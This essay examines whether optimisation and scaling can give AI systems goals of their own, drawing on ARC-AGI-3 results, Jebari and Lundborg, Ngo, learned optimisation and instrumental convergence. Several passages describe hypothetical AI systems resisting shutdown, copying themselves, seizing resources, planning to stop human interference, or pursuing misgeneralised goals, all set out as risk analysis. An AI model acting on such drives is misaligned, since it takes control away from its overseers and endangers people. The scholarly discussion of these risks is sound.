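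The philosopher Adam Bales also disputes the earlier steps. According to a summary by Riley Harris, he rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory, illustrates the problem with the second claim. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of something it dreads, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, and nobody has found a series of trades that would guarantee it a loss.

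Evidence about real systems could still be relevant to whether AI will avoid exploitation. But it can't justify inferring that a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function, because any behaviour would meet that condition.

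## Checking what scaling results support

Many people who expect scaling to produce general intelligence don't rely on a theory of reward or coherence. They rely on the record so far. From about 2019 AI companies trained larger and larger language models on more and more text, and test scores kept rising. The argument from this trend goes roughly as follows:

1. Adding computation and data has kept giving AI systems new abilities.
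2. It will go on doing so.
3. A system that keeps gaining abilities in this way will eventually have general intelligence.
4. Therefore, adding computation and data will produce general intelligence.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote *Will scaling work* (2023) as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. He thinks that if language models keep improving with scale, there is reason to expect AI that can automate most mental work by 2040, or much sooner. If they don't, he expects it to take much longer. His Skeptic objects that companies are about to run out of good text to train on.

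Running out of text would be a reason to doubt that the trend will continue, but it wouldn't make the extrapolation circular, because anyone can check the scores and a prediction based on them can fail. In July 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's new model had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, up from 0.43% for its predecessor three months earlier. He remarked, a little mockingly, that anyone who extended the line would expect AI to master the games by the end of the year. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup.

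However, the trend has continued partly because researchers found a new method. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the games, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that until 2024 the main approach was to train bigger models on more text, which did little for scores on its first set of puzzles. Scores rose sharply when systems began to reason at length before answering. Even in March 2026, the latest models without that ability did badly on those puzzles. Anyone who extends the trend is therefore betting on further discoveries as well as more computation. That weakens the argument but doesn't make it circular.

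The argument can beg the question when it moves from rising scores to general intelligence. Nearly all these scores measure success at goals that somebody supplied. A maths problem has a right answer, and a programming task comes with tests. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, reasoning models can automate an area of work if they already have enough knowledge of it and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct.

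If a music school's pupils play the set pieces better every year, that is good evidence that next year's pupils will play them better still. It is much weaker evidence that any of them will compose, because the examiners have never asked for a composition. To predict that some will compose, the school would need a further premise, such as that people who play well enough usually start to write their own music.

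The scaling argument needs a similar premise to support a conclusion about goal-setting, perhaps that any system good enough at achieving the goals it is given will begin to set its own. Proponents who just assume this beg the question against critics like Roitblat, who doubt it. Proponents who use "general intelligence" in their usual sense don't need the premise, and can reasonably treat the trend as evidence.

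### Pinker, Aaronson and the word "smarter"

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether larger language models would lead to general intelligence. Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless, except as a name for the statistical measure behind IQ tests. He finds most accounts of artificial general intelligence mystical or circular. For example, he says that defining it as "smarter than humans in every way" begs the question of what "smarter" means.

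Strictly, this objects to a definition rather than an argument. But if nobody can say what "smarter" means, a chart of increasingly smart systems has no units on its vertical axis, so we can't predict anything by extending the line.

Pinker would define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) quotes a reader who noticed that this is almost word for word John McCarthy's definition, which Sutton uses. Yet Pinker draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Whether a basketball strategy is clever can depend on whether you want to win or lose, and on whether you are playing by professional or college rules. He infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and expects only "better and better gadgets".

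That doesn't quite follow, because a good coach can read the college rulebook and change the strategy. Proponents have this kind of flexibility in mind when they call intelligence general. Pinker also thinks all goals have to come from outside the system, and that natural selection gave people theirs, so he doesn't fault machines for having goals that somebody else supplied. His objection therefore doesn't help critics who want intelligence to include goal-setting.

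Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence, so he offers the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If thinking is a kind of computation, as Aaronson assumes he and Pinker both believe, the AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson argues that almost anyone would call such a machine superintelligent, so whether people can build one is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

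Pinker told Aaronson that the example only put off defining the word. He said that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", including world affairs, where Einstein thought only a world government could prevent humanity's self-destruction. Pinker added that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that experiments would still take just as long. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts in that search before anyone sped him up.

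Aaronson is right that a clear example can partly substitute for a definition. People could tell a hot stove from a cold one long before physicists defined temperature. But his simulated Einstein shows at most that a machine could have general intelligence, not that optimisation would produce it. Aaronson accepts this when he says someone could consistently hold that language models have taken us 0% of the way there. The simulation is also no evidence about where goals come from, since Einstein's curiosity about physics would be copied along with the rest of his brain.

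Aaronson also compares AI with the early weeks of the Covid pandemic. In February 2020 serious people looked for reasons a simple extrapolation must be wrong, and in March they saw that it was right. Pinker calls the analogy unhelpful. Nobody can count units of intelligence the way health officials could count infected people.

Proponents can avoid this problem by predicting particular abilities. In 2022 Aaronson listed several to look out for by 2030, including original mathematical proofs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. Mathematicians can check a proof without agreeing on what "smarter" means, but the proof doesn't show whether the machine would ever have chosen to work on the problem.

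### Sutton's objection to language models

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote "Reward is enough", argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computation tend eventually to outperform methods built on human knowledge. He draws this lesson from about 70 years of AI research. People often cite the essay as a reason to build bigger language models.

But in *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that he isn't sure language models are among the methods that will win out. They use enormous amounts of computation, but also enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would see as another case of the bitter lesson.

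He and Silver named this alternative in the title of *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). In the version he described to Patel, an agent learns from reward throughout its life, with no separate training phase. Its knowledge is about its own stream of sensations, actions and rewards, such as what will follow a certain action, so it can always test that knowledge against what happens next.

Patel asked how this could work for a goal like building a company, where the payoff might come once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The agent learns to estimate how well things will turn out from any situation s. If that estimate is V(s), the agent can reinforce a step by the amount

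δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the situation it leads to, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, without discounting, and thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. It captures a rook and now estimates 70%. The reward so far is 0, but δ is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the capture becomes more likely in similar positions, long before the game ends. A single distant goal can shape a great many small decisions this way.

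Sutton thinks language models have no goal. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and thinks a system without one is just behaving. Patel suggested that the models' goal is to predict the next token (which can be a word or part of a word). Sutton said this isn't a "substantive goal", because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

Sutton has a point about the training loop. A robot vacuum cleaner's movements affect which furniture it encounters, but when a language model learns from existing text, the probability it gives the next word doesn't change what that word is. The reward argument was always about agents whose actions affect what happens to them, so he can defend it and reject scaled prediction without contradicting himself.

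Sutton's objection differs from Roitblat's, which is that people supply the goal. He doesn't mind who supplies it, and told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary". It might be winning for a chess program, or pleasure and the avoidance of pain for an animal. A machine could meet all of Sutton's requirements and, like the pebble collector, still pursue only what its designer chose.

Patel's best reply is that companies now go beyond prediction and also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems with checkable answers. One such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argued that it must have had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton more or less conceded this, saying that such models can have the goal of finding a proof and that someone has "in some way" given it to them. He added that mathematics is a special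 case, because a machine can work out the consequences of assumptions by computing but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it.

After that concession, the dispute is mostly about whether language models are a good place to start. Patel thinks they could supply the background knowledge that makes later learning from experience possible, much as a young hunter in the Arctic first copies his elders. Sutton regards imitation as a small addition to trial and error, and points out that squirrels learn without schooling. He also says that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. These are predictions about which systems will work better, so neither side begs the question.

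Sutton comes closer to begging the question when he discusses generalisation, or applying what one has learned to new cases. He thinks nothing in the usual training method makes a system generalise well, and that when a system does, it is because researchers adjusted it until it did. Patel mentioned the variety of Olympiad problems that models can solve. Sutton answered that if a problem has only one solution, finding it doesn't count as generalising. Patel then brought up programming, where many solutions work and models increasingly produce ones that experienced developers like. Sutton again credited people. If he credits researchers with every success, it is hard to see what result could change his mind.

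Comments under *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dispute the link between goals and intelligence. One accuses Sutton of confusing intelligence with life, since bacteria seek food and avoid danger without being intelligent. Another accepts McCarthy's definition but points out that the goals needn't be the agent's own, because we can easily imagine an intelligent servant. Sutton could agree about the servant. The example is a bigger problem for critics who make goal-setting part of intelligence, since they have to explain why a brilliant servant would be less intelligent for doing only what his employer asked.

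### Games that don't explain how to win

In most tests the machine is told what to do, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to find out. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures, so the player has to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

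Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. Its score for a level compares the number of moves an AI needs, a, with the number that a fairly good first-time human player needed, h:

score = (h/a)²

If the person needed 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An AI that takes fewer moves than the person gets a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

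Squaring is meant to discourage blind trial and error, which can win without any idea of the goal. The best entry in a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58%. It learned to predict which actions would change the picture and tried as many of them as it could, so that it might reach a winning combination by chance.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score as 0.37%, but the Foundation's revised table lists 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

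*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses histories that grow too long. According to ARC Prize, the harnesses differ in how much the model can remember, and neither contains hints about how to win. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

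According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, had already ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games but allowed general settings that any customer can use. The distinction matters because people can put their own solutions into a harness. Using a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another.

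Companies could also prepare a model by training it on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder describes a private test of puzzle games, called Witness, where Opus 5 outperformed its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than the older model. This doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on similar games, but it is a reason for caution about how far the ARC-AGI-3 scores carry over to other games. The same caution applies to Astra, which came out even later.

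Even so, Astra's result answers some of the critics' objections. Roitblat objected that AlphaZero's designers had given it the rules of its games. Astra had to work out the rules and the winning conditions, and ARC Prize found that it wrote the rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. Sutton had told Patel that language models make no changes when something unexpected happens. Astra could hardly have learned an unfamiliar game so quickly without making such changes, although they may have been only in its notes and reasoning, not in its parameters.

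### Whether finding a goal counts as setting one

The Foundation lists goal-setting among the four abilities the games test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defines it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions, and adds that the agent must choose its goals based on "its own intrinsic drive" and clues in the environment. Earlier, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) called a similar ability "goal acquisition". In September, ARC Prize described goal-setting as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards" and did not mention a drive.

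The September wording fits the games better. In the official test described in the paper, the model's instructions include "Your goal is to win." The model therefore has its overall goal before it makes a move, but has to discover what winning involves. A new employee whose boss says only "do well here" is in much the same position. She may need a lot of intelligence to work out what the boss wants, but the boss decides what that is.

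The designer of each game also decides in advance what counts as winning. Suppose a player decides that it would be satisfying to arrange the coloured cells into a symmetrical pattern, and spends the whole game doing it well. If the winning condition was to move a block into a corner, the player scores zero. The accountant who takes up the cello can't be wrong in this way, because nobody decided beforehand what his hobby should be. The games reward players for finding the designer's goal and penalise them for replacing it with their own, so a high score can't show that a machine sets goals in the critics' sense.

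People took the test under similar conditions. The Foundation paid them between $115 and $140 for a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They presumably set goals in the rest of their lives, but the games didn't measure that either. A machine that scores as well as they do has matched them at exploring, working out rules and finding a hidden target.

Some of what people do in the games is a little closer to goal-setting. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026) presents recordings of people thinking aloud as they played and compares the players with language-model agents. Both groups often tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without a definite one. Someone who presses a key just to see what happens may be curious for its own sake or may be collecting information that will help her win, and we can't tell which from the games.

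A defender of the benchmark could say that this requirement is too strict. Outside games, people also get many of their goals by working out what a situation calls for, as when a visitor sees the host struggling with the dishes and starts drying them without being asked. If critics count this as goal-setting, Astra's performance is some evidence of goal-setting too. If they don't, because the visitor already wanted to be considerate, they need to say which human goals do count, and there may be fewer than they expected.

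### The critics' record

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, replied to Roitblat's TechTalks essay that he had seen many arguments of this form over the years. He wrote that neural networks had always eventually managed the tasks that critics called conceptually impossible.

Downes makes a strong claim with "always", and he lists no cases in his short comment. But he has some support from people on the other side. Pinker admits that large networks refuted his intuitions about what they could do, and Sutton told Patel that he was surprised by how well they handled language. Such judgements can also go out of date quickly. In March the Foundation presented the ARC-AGI-3 games as showing a clear gap between people and machines, but six months later a machine was playing most levels in fewer moves than the median person.

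This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says a neural network could never do a particular task. But it doesn't show that the argument for scaling avoids circularity, because a circular argument can have a true conclusion. The record also covers only tasks where someone could recognise success. Critics who say a machine will never set its own goals haven't yet named such a task, so they can't claim that machines keep failing at it, and Downes can't count it among the tasks machines have since mastered.

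## Checking whether new goals can come only from old ones

In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that an agent can get new desires only from desires it already has or from some outside influence, so a specialised machine can't turn itself into a general agent just by becoming more intelligent. This gives critics a reason to say that a machine will never set its own goals.

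They argue against a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously from powerful search processes. They don't make a full case against a different scenario, in which researchers build a general agent and mistake it for a specialised one, though they think that is unlikely too.

The argument uses a common philosophical model of action, in which an agent acts on beliefs and desires. Better beliefs don't by themselves give an agent anything to pursue. In Jebari and Lundborg's 2019 preprint, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. A desire is *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations, and an agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger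 is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it leads to a desire to eat the salad. A thermostat desires only to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading, and that desire doesn't lead to any others.

In steps, the argument is:

1. The world can correct an agent's beliefs but not its desires.
2. So an agent gets a new desire only by deriving it from desires it already has, or through an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.
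3. A derived desire is never more productive than the desire it came from.
4. A general agent needs productive desires.
5. Therefore, a specialised agent can't become a general agent without outside influence.

The first step is that experience can correct beliefs but not desires. Someone who believes it is raining can look out of the window and find that she is wrong, but nothing she sees there can show that a wish for rain is wrong. If she comes to want rain, it will be because she already wants something that rain would bring, such as a good crop of beans.

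### AlphaZero, the paper-clip maker and Iron Ore AI

Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent at chess, but in their view it desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches, because if it did, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. From its one desire it can derive a narrower one, such as to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but it will never derive a desire to make paper clips, however good at chess it becomes.

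The reverse is possible. A standard example in writing about AI risk is a machine that wants to make as many paper clips as it can. It would want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it believed this would lead to more paper clips. If it believed people would try to stop it, it would want to remove that threat, and many complicated desires might follow.

Iron Ore AI is an invented machine that wants to turn iron ore into pig iron but isn't very intelligent and knows very little, so its makers take it for a specialised system. As it improves, it realises that more intelligence would help it make more iron. Later it learns that a lot of ore lies under towns, that removing the towns is the best way to get at it, and that people would resent this, so it starts planning how to keep them from interfering. Jebari and Lundborg argue that the machine's desire was productive all along and that it lacked only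 intelligence, rather like a dog, so this isn't a case of a specialised agent becoming general. They think only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build such a machine.

One comment under the AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* calls this category circular, because the only way to tell an Iron Ore AI from an AlphaZero is to run both and see. The complaint is about right, and the third step of the argument shows why. Write S(D) for the set of situations in which a desire D can direct behaviour, either directly or through desires derived from it. If E is one of those derived desires, then every situation that E covers is one that D covers through E:

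S(E) ⊆ S(D)

So if productivity is the range of situations a desire covers, no derived desire can be more productive than its source. The third step is therefore true by definition, so we can't use it to identify which machines have unproductive desires. If a machine that seemed specialised started to act in many kinds of situations, we would have to conclude that its original desire had been productive after all.

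To avoid this, Jebari and Lundborg need a way to identify unproductive desires in advance. For simple machines, they look at the instructions. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to want a clean room, but its instruction may be only to change direction when it bumps into something. They reason the same way about a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a program earns points when its character saves sheep in a maze, and learns to keep the character away from a wolf. Tegmark says the program has acquired a desire to preserve itself. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has learned a sequence of left, right, up and down moves, and wouldn't avoid a different predator.

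That is a fair reading of that program, but it relies on knowing what the program learned. Nobody wrote the parameters of a trained network, so we can't look up its instructions. The wording of a desire isn't much help in judging how general it is either. Jebari and Lundborg themselves point out that "avoid pain" sounds specific but is very general, since animals apply it to many different things that might hurt them.

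AlphaZero may be limited by how little it knows (its map) rather than by its goal (its destination). Suppose its only goal were still to reach winning positions on its digital board, but it knew about electricity, computers and people. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, an instrumental goal of the kind Bostrom expects most capable agents to have.

### The regress of desires

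Ngo objects that if every desire came from an earlier one, no agent could have acquired its first desire. Similarly, saying that each cook in a family learned a recipe from her mother explains how the latest cook got it, but not how the recipe originated.

Jebari and Lundborg can stop the regress because their second step allows for outside influence. Ngo is criticising a passage where they omit outside influence and write that desires can be reinforced only from within. He thinks they have confused two ways of getting a desire. One is to reason from an existing desire, as when someone who wants to visit her sister in Lisbon realises she needs a plane ticket. The other is for something to change the system itself.

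Ngo's example of the second way is training an AI to play StarCraft, a strategy game. The AI starts with no desires, but training changes its parameters until it desires to win. It didn't reason its way to this desire from an older one, because it had none. The update rule had no desire to pass on either, since it is only arithmetic. If Ngo is right, a process without desires can produce a system that has them, and the regress ends there.

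Jebari and Lundborg credit even a thermostat with a desire, so they can't easily deny that the StarCraft player has one, though a sceptic could. Ngo is stricter. He thinks unproductive desires shouldn't count as desires, since otherwise a rock could have them, but he regards this as mostly a dispute about words. Another comment under his post compares a robot whose code makes it twitch with one that tries to twitch as many times as possible before it is destroyed, and only the second has any reason to protect itself.

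The disagreement over how to define intelligence matters more here. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. According to Ngo, the published article misquotes this as "its goals". Under the misquoted definition, a machine whose only goal was never to do anything would be superintelligent, because it would succeed almost everywhere and easily outperform people, who would get hungry or bored and do something. The original definition requires the ability to achieve many different goals, so AlphaZero doesn't have much intelligence by that measure. Proponents of scaling usually have the original definition in mind, so they needn't accept that a machine can be both superintelligent and completely specialised.

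### Whether training is an outside influence

Jebari and Lundborg's best answer to the StarCraft example is that training is an outside influence, which their argument never ruled out. They say something similar about natural selection. Animals acquired productive desires without a designer, but selection pressure acted on them from outside as "a kind of 'programmer'". They accept that a process like this could make an AI more general without human involvement, though they expect it to be slow unless researchers guide it.

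This answer is consistent, but proponents of scaling could accept nearly all of it. Their argument is about what training will produce. They don't claim that a chess program with fixed parameters will acquire a goal unrelated to chess just by running for long enough. Ngo adds that Bostrom's example of spontaneous emergence was an evolutionary search, which is a type of optimisation. If optimisation counts as an outside influence, then Jebari and Lundborg haven't refuted Bostrom either.

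The published article's abstract says that general agency can't arise through an "endogenous process (i.e. self-improvement)", meaning a process inside the agent. Defenders of the argument could therefore claim only that a machine can't make *itself* general, even if training could. But an agent's own actions can give it a desire that it didn't derive from its existing ones. For example, a teenager who starts smoking to impress her friends may still want cigarettes two years later, when the friends have moved away. She lit every cigarette herself, but she didn't derive the craving from her wish to impress anyone; it arose because nicotine changed her brain. A machine that retrained itself to play better chess might likewise end up with a desire it had no reason to want, and the new desire wouldn't necessarily be narrower than the old one.

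If Jebari and Lundborg count this as an inside process, it is a counterexample to their second step. If they count it as an outside influence because it changed the system without reasoning, then "outside" no longer describes where the change came from. The second step then reduces to the claim that any desire an agent didn't derive from other desires came about in some other way, which is trivially true.

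### Where the agent ends

The word "outside" also requires a boundary, and Ngo thinks the choice of boundary is arbitrary. The policy is the part of a system that chooses its actions, and the optimiser is the rule that updates the policy. We can call the policy the agent and treat the optimiser as something separate that acts on it, or we can say that a single agent contains both. Researchers use both descriptions.

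Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner records its runs during the day and updates its own parameters at night. If the agent is only the policy, the nightly update is an outside influence, and Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion still holds. But if the agent is the whole machine, any new goal came from inside it. The machine and its behaviour are the same under either definition.

Jebari and Lundborg could say that the whole machine was a general agent from the start, because its optimiser can adapt the policy to a wide range of circumstances. Ngo replies that an optimiser is a simple, blind process, and that a process that can give rise to a general agent isn't itself one. Besides, if an untrained policy with an optimiser is already a general agent, so is Bostrom's evolutionary search, in which case Bostrom never claimed that a general agent would emerge from something less general.

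In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem affects agency as a whole. (Two of them, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, also co-wrote "Reward is enough".) They start from a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame. For example, a person with a stick can count as an agent holding a tool or as one larger agent. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, or might have no meaningful goal.

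One of their sources, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), defines an agent roughly as something that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects. Applied to the vacuum cleaner, this definition gives different results for the two boundaries. If someone reversed the motor so that it blew dust out, a policy with fixed parameters might carry on as before, but the whole machine, including its nightly updates, would learn to do something else. According to Abel and colleagues, Kenton's group accept that their findings depend on which variables they put in the model.

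*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests a way to draw the boundary that isn't arbitrary. It treats an agent as a physical system that defines and maintains its own borders and whose actions originate within them. An engineer set the vacuum cleaner's borders, so it probably fails this test whether we put the optimiser inside or outside them. That would give critics a principled reason to deny that it is an agent, but they would first have to defend the definition. Abel and colleagues offer only a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come.

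Choosing a boundary can't change what a machine will do. Jebari and Lundborg call their analysis good news about the risks of AI, since it suggests that people can limit the creation of general agents. That may be partly right, because people decide what to train, but it is much less reassuring if training can produce a general agent that nobody intended.

### Learned optimisers

Ngo's StarCraft player ends up with roughly the goal its designers intended. If training could only copy the designers' objective into a system, critics could still say that the designers set the goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain how training could instead produce a system with a different objective.

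*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes what people optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap isn't searching for anything. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. A trained network might also be one, if it works by considering plans and picking the best. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word it takes to mean "below", and the network's internal objective is its learned goal.

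Always going left doesn't make the robot an optimiser under this definition. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it, so behaviour alone can't establish whether something is one.

Their main example of a learned goal going wrong is a system that learns to find its way through mazes. The designers' objective gives a score of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors happen to be red. An objective that gave 1 for reaching something red would produce the same scores. The update rule works only from the scores, so it can't favour one goal over the other. In a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, the trained system may go skilfully to the red object. Nobody wrote "reach red things" into the code, and the designers may never have thought of it.

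It isn't obvious why training would produce a system that searches at all, rather than a large collection of habits. Simple rules are enough for perfect noughts and crosses, for example. Hubinger and colleagues answer with a small model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit cuts the set of possible policies in half. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a search process that supplies x bits in whatever situation it meets costs f(x) bits of training. Training spreads the remaining bits over all N situations, so each situation gets

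(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, with invented numbers, that P is 1,000 and that building a search process worth 10 bits takes 400 of that. With 10 kinds of situation, habits alone give each one 1,000/10 = 100 bits, while building the search process gives 600/10 + 10 = 70, so habits do better. With 100 kinds of situation, habits give 10 bits and the search process gives 6 + 10 = 16. The two are equal when N, the number of kinds of situation, is f(x)/x = 400/10 = 40, and above that search does better. In a varied enough environment, it is therefore better to produce something that can work out what to do as situations arise.

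They also think that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short method for solving mazes may be simpler than a long list of turns, even if the system only ever sees one maze. But training usually improves a system in small steps, so it might never reach a search process that is useless until most of it is in place. A penalty on computing time would also favour habits over search.

Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy. It assumes that the situations have nothing in common and that the amount of optimisation needed to produce a search process doesn't depend on the number of situations. They also admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal. But the argument doesn't beg the question, because someone who doubts that optimisation can produce goals can accept the arithmetic, ask whether its assumptions hold for real training, and look for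 evidence of search inside trained networks.

### Turner on reward

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, sets out a dispute between the researcher Alex Turner and the writer Gwern about whether a learning system that has a goal must have reward as its goal. Turner denies that trained agents generally aim at reward. He thinks reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever thinking led to the reward.

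For example, when you enjoy a pizza with friends, the reward strengthens the thoughts that got you there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see them". Very few of those thoughts were about reward, so you mostly become more interested in pizza and friends. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may come to care about getting rubbish into bins. If it later finds the button that delivers the reward, it may have a reason not to press it, because doing so would make it care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

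The usual counterargument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it will produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects equally.

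Turner's claim is mainly about methods that directly make successful actions more probable, like the update rule for the robot vacuum cleaner. Gwern argues that reward is the target for many other methods, and he seems right about at least some of them. A program that chooses each move by calculating which will bring the most reward is aiming at reward in a fairly literal sense. Turner has also given up his argument that agents wouldn't know about reward early enough in training to start wanting it. He hadn't realised that language models read about reward before they receive any. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to appear spontaneously.

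Researchers could test this by having a system choose between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting reward. The result would not affect the charge of circularity, because Silver and colleagues' argument requires that reward produce abilities, and it could do that whether or not the resulting system has reward as a goal.

Designers can also cause a mismatch through what they reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they think will help them get it. A school might reward attendance because it wants pupils to learn. A system trained on that reward could come to pursue attendance for its own sake, even when pupils learn nothing.

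### Whether training explains goal-setting or only moves it

If goal-setting means coming to have a goal that nobody supplied, then the maze system has done it, because its designers gave it the goal of reaching doors and it goes after red things instead. We can explain where the new goal came from without mentioning anyone who chose it, so the explanation doesn't assume an earlier act of goal-setting of the same kind and isn't circular. Whether real systems behave like this has to be tested by experiment.

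Critics can rightly reply that people still supplied a lot, including the scoring rule and the mazes. If they had painted half the doors blue, the system would probably have learned something else. Training therefore moves part of the question from why the system pursues red things to why someone built those mazes and rewarded reaching the door. The same is true of the baker's recipe, but in both cases the rest of the explanation is still informative.

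They can also say that the system just found itself with a goal, whereas setting a goal means choosing it. That distinction is reasonable, and neither Hubinger's nor Turner's account explains how a system could look at its goals, decide that one was silly and drop it. But a critic who requires choice faces the regress that Ngo described. If the retired accountant chose the cello because he wanted to make something beautiful, for example, then he already had that desire, and we can ask where it came from. If he had no reason and one day simply wanted to play, then he found himself with a goal, just as the system did.

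## Separating instrumental goals from terminal goals

The main reply to the charge of circularity is that optimisation only has to explain how a system that already has a terminal goal comes to set many instrumental goals, not where the first terminal goal came from. Somebody may have to give a machine the goal of collecting pebbles, but the machine can then look for a cart to carry them without being told to.

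The idea comes largely from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He expects advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he predicts that such a robot will stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) explains the first prediction. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro considers this argument simple, but reports that very clever people still dispute it.

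Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "instrumental convergence" to mean that some things are useful for almost any terminal goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever else they want. He lists staying in existence, keeping the same terminal goals, thinking better, having better technology and getting more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Few people have an urge to fill in a tax return, but many have a good reason to, since trouble with the tax authorities would interfere with most of their other goals.

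### Collecting pebbles by hand or with a cart

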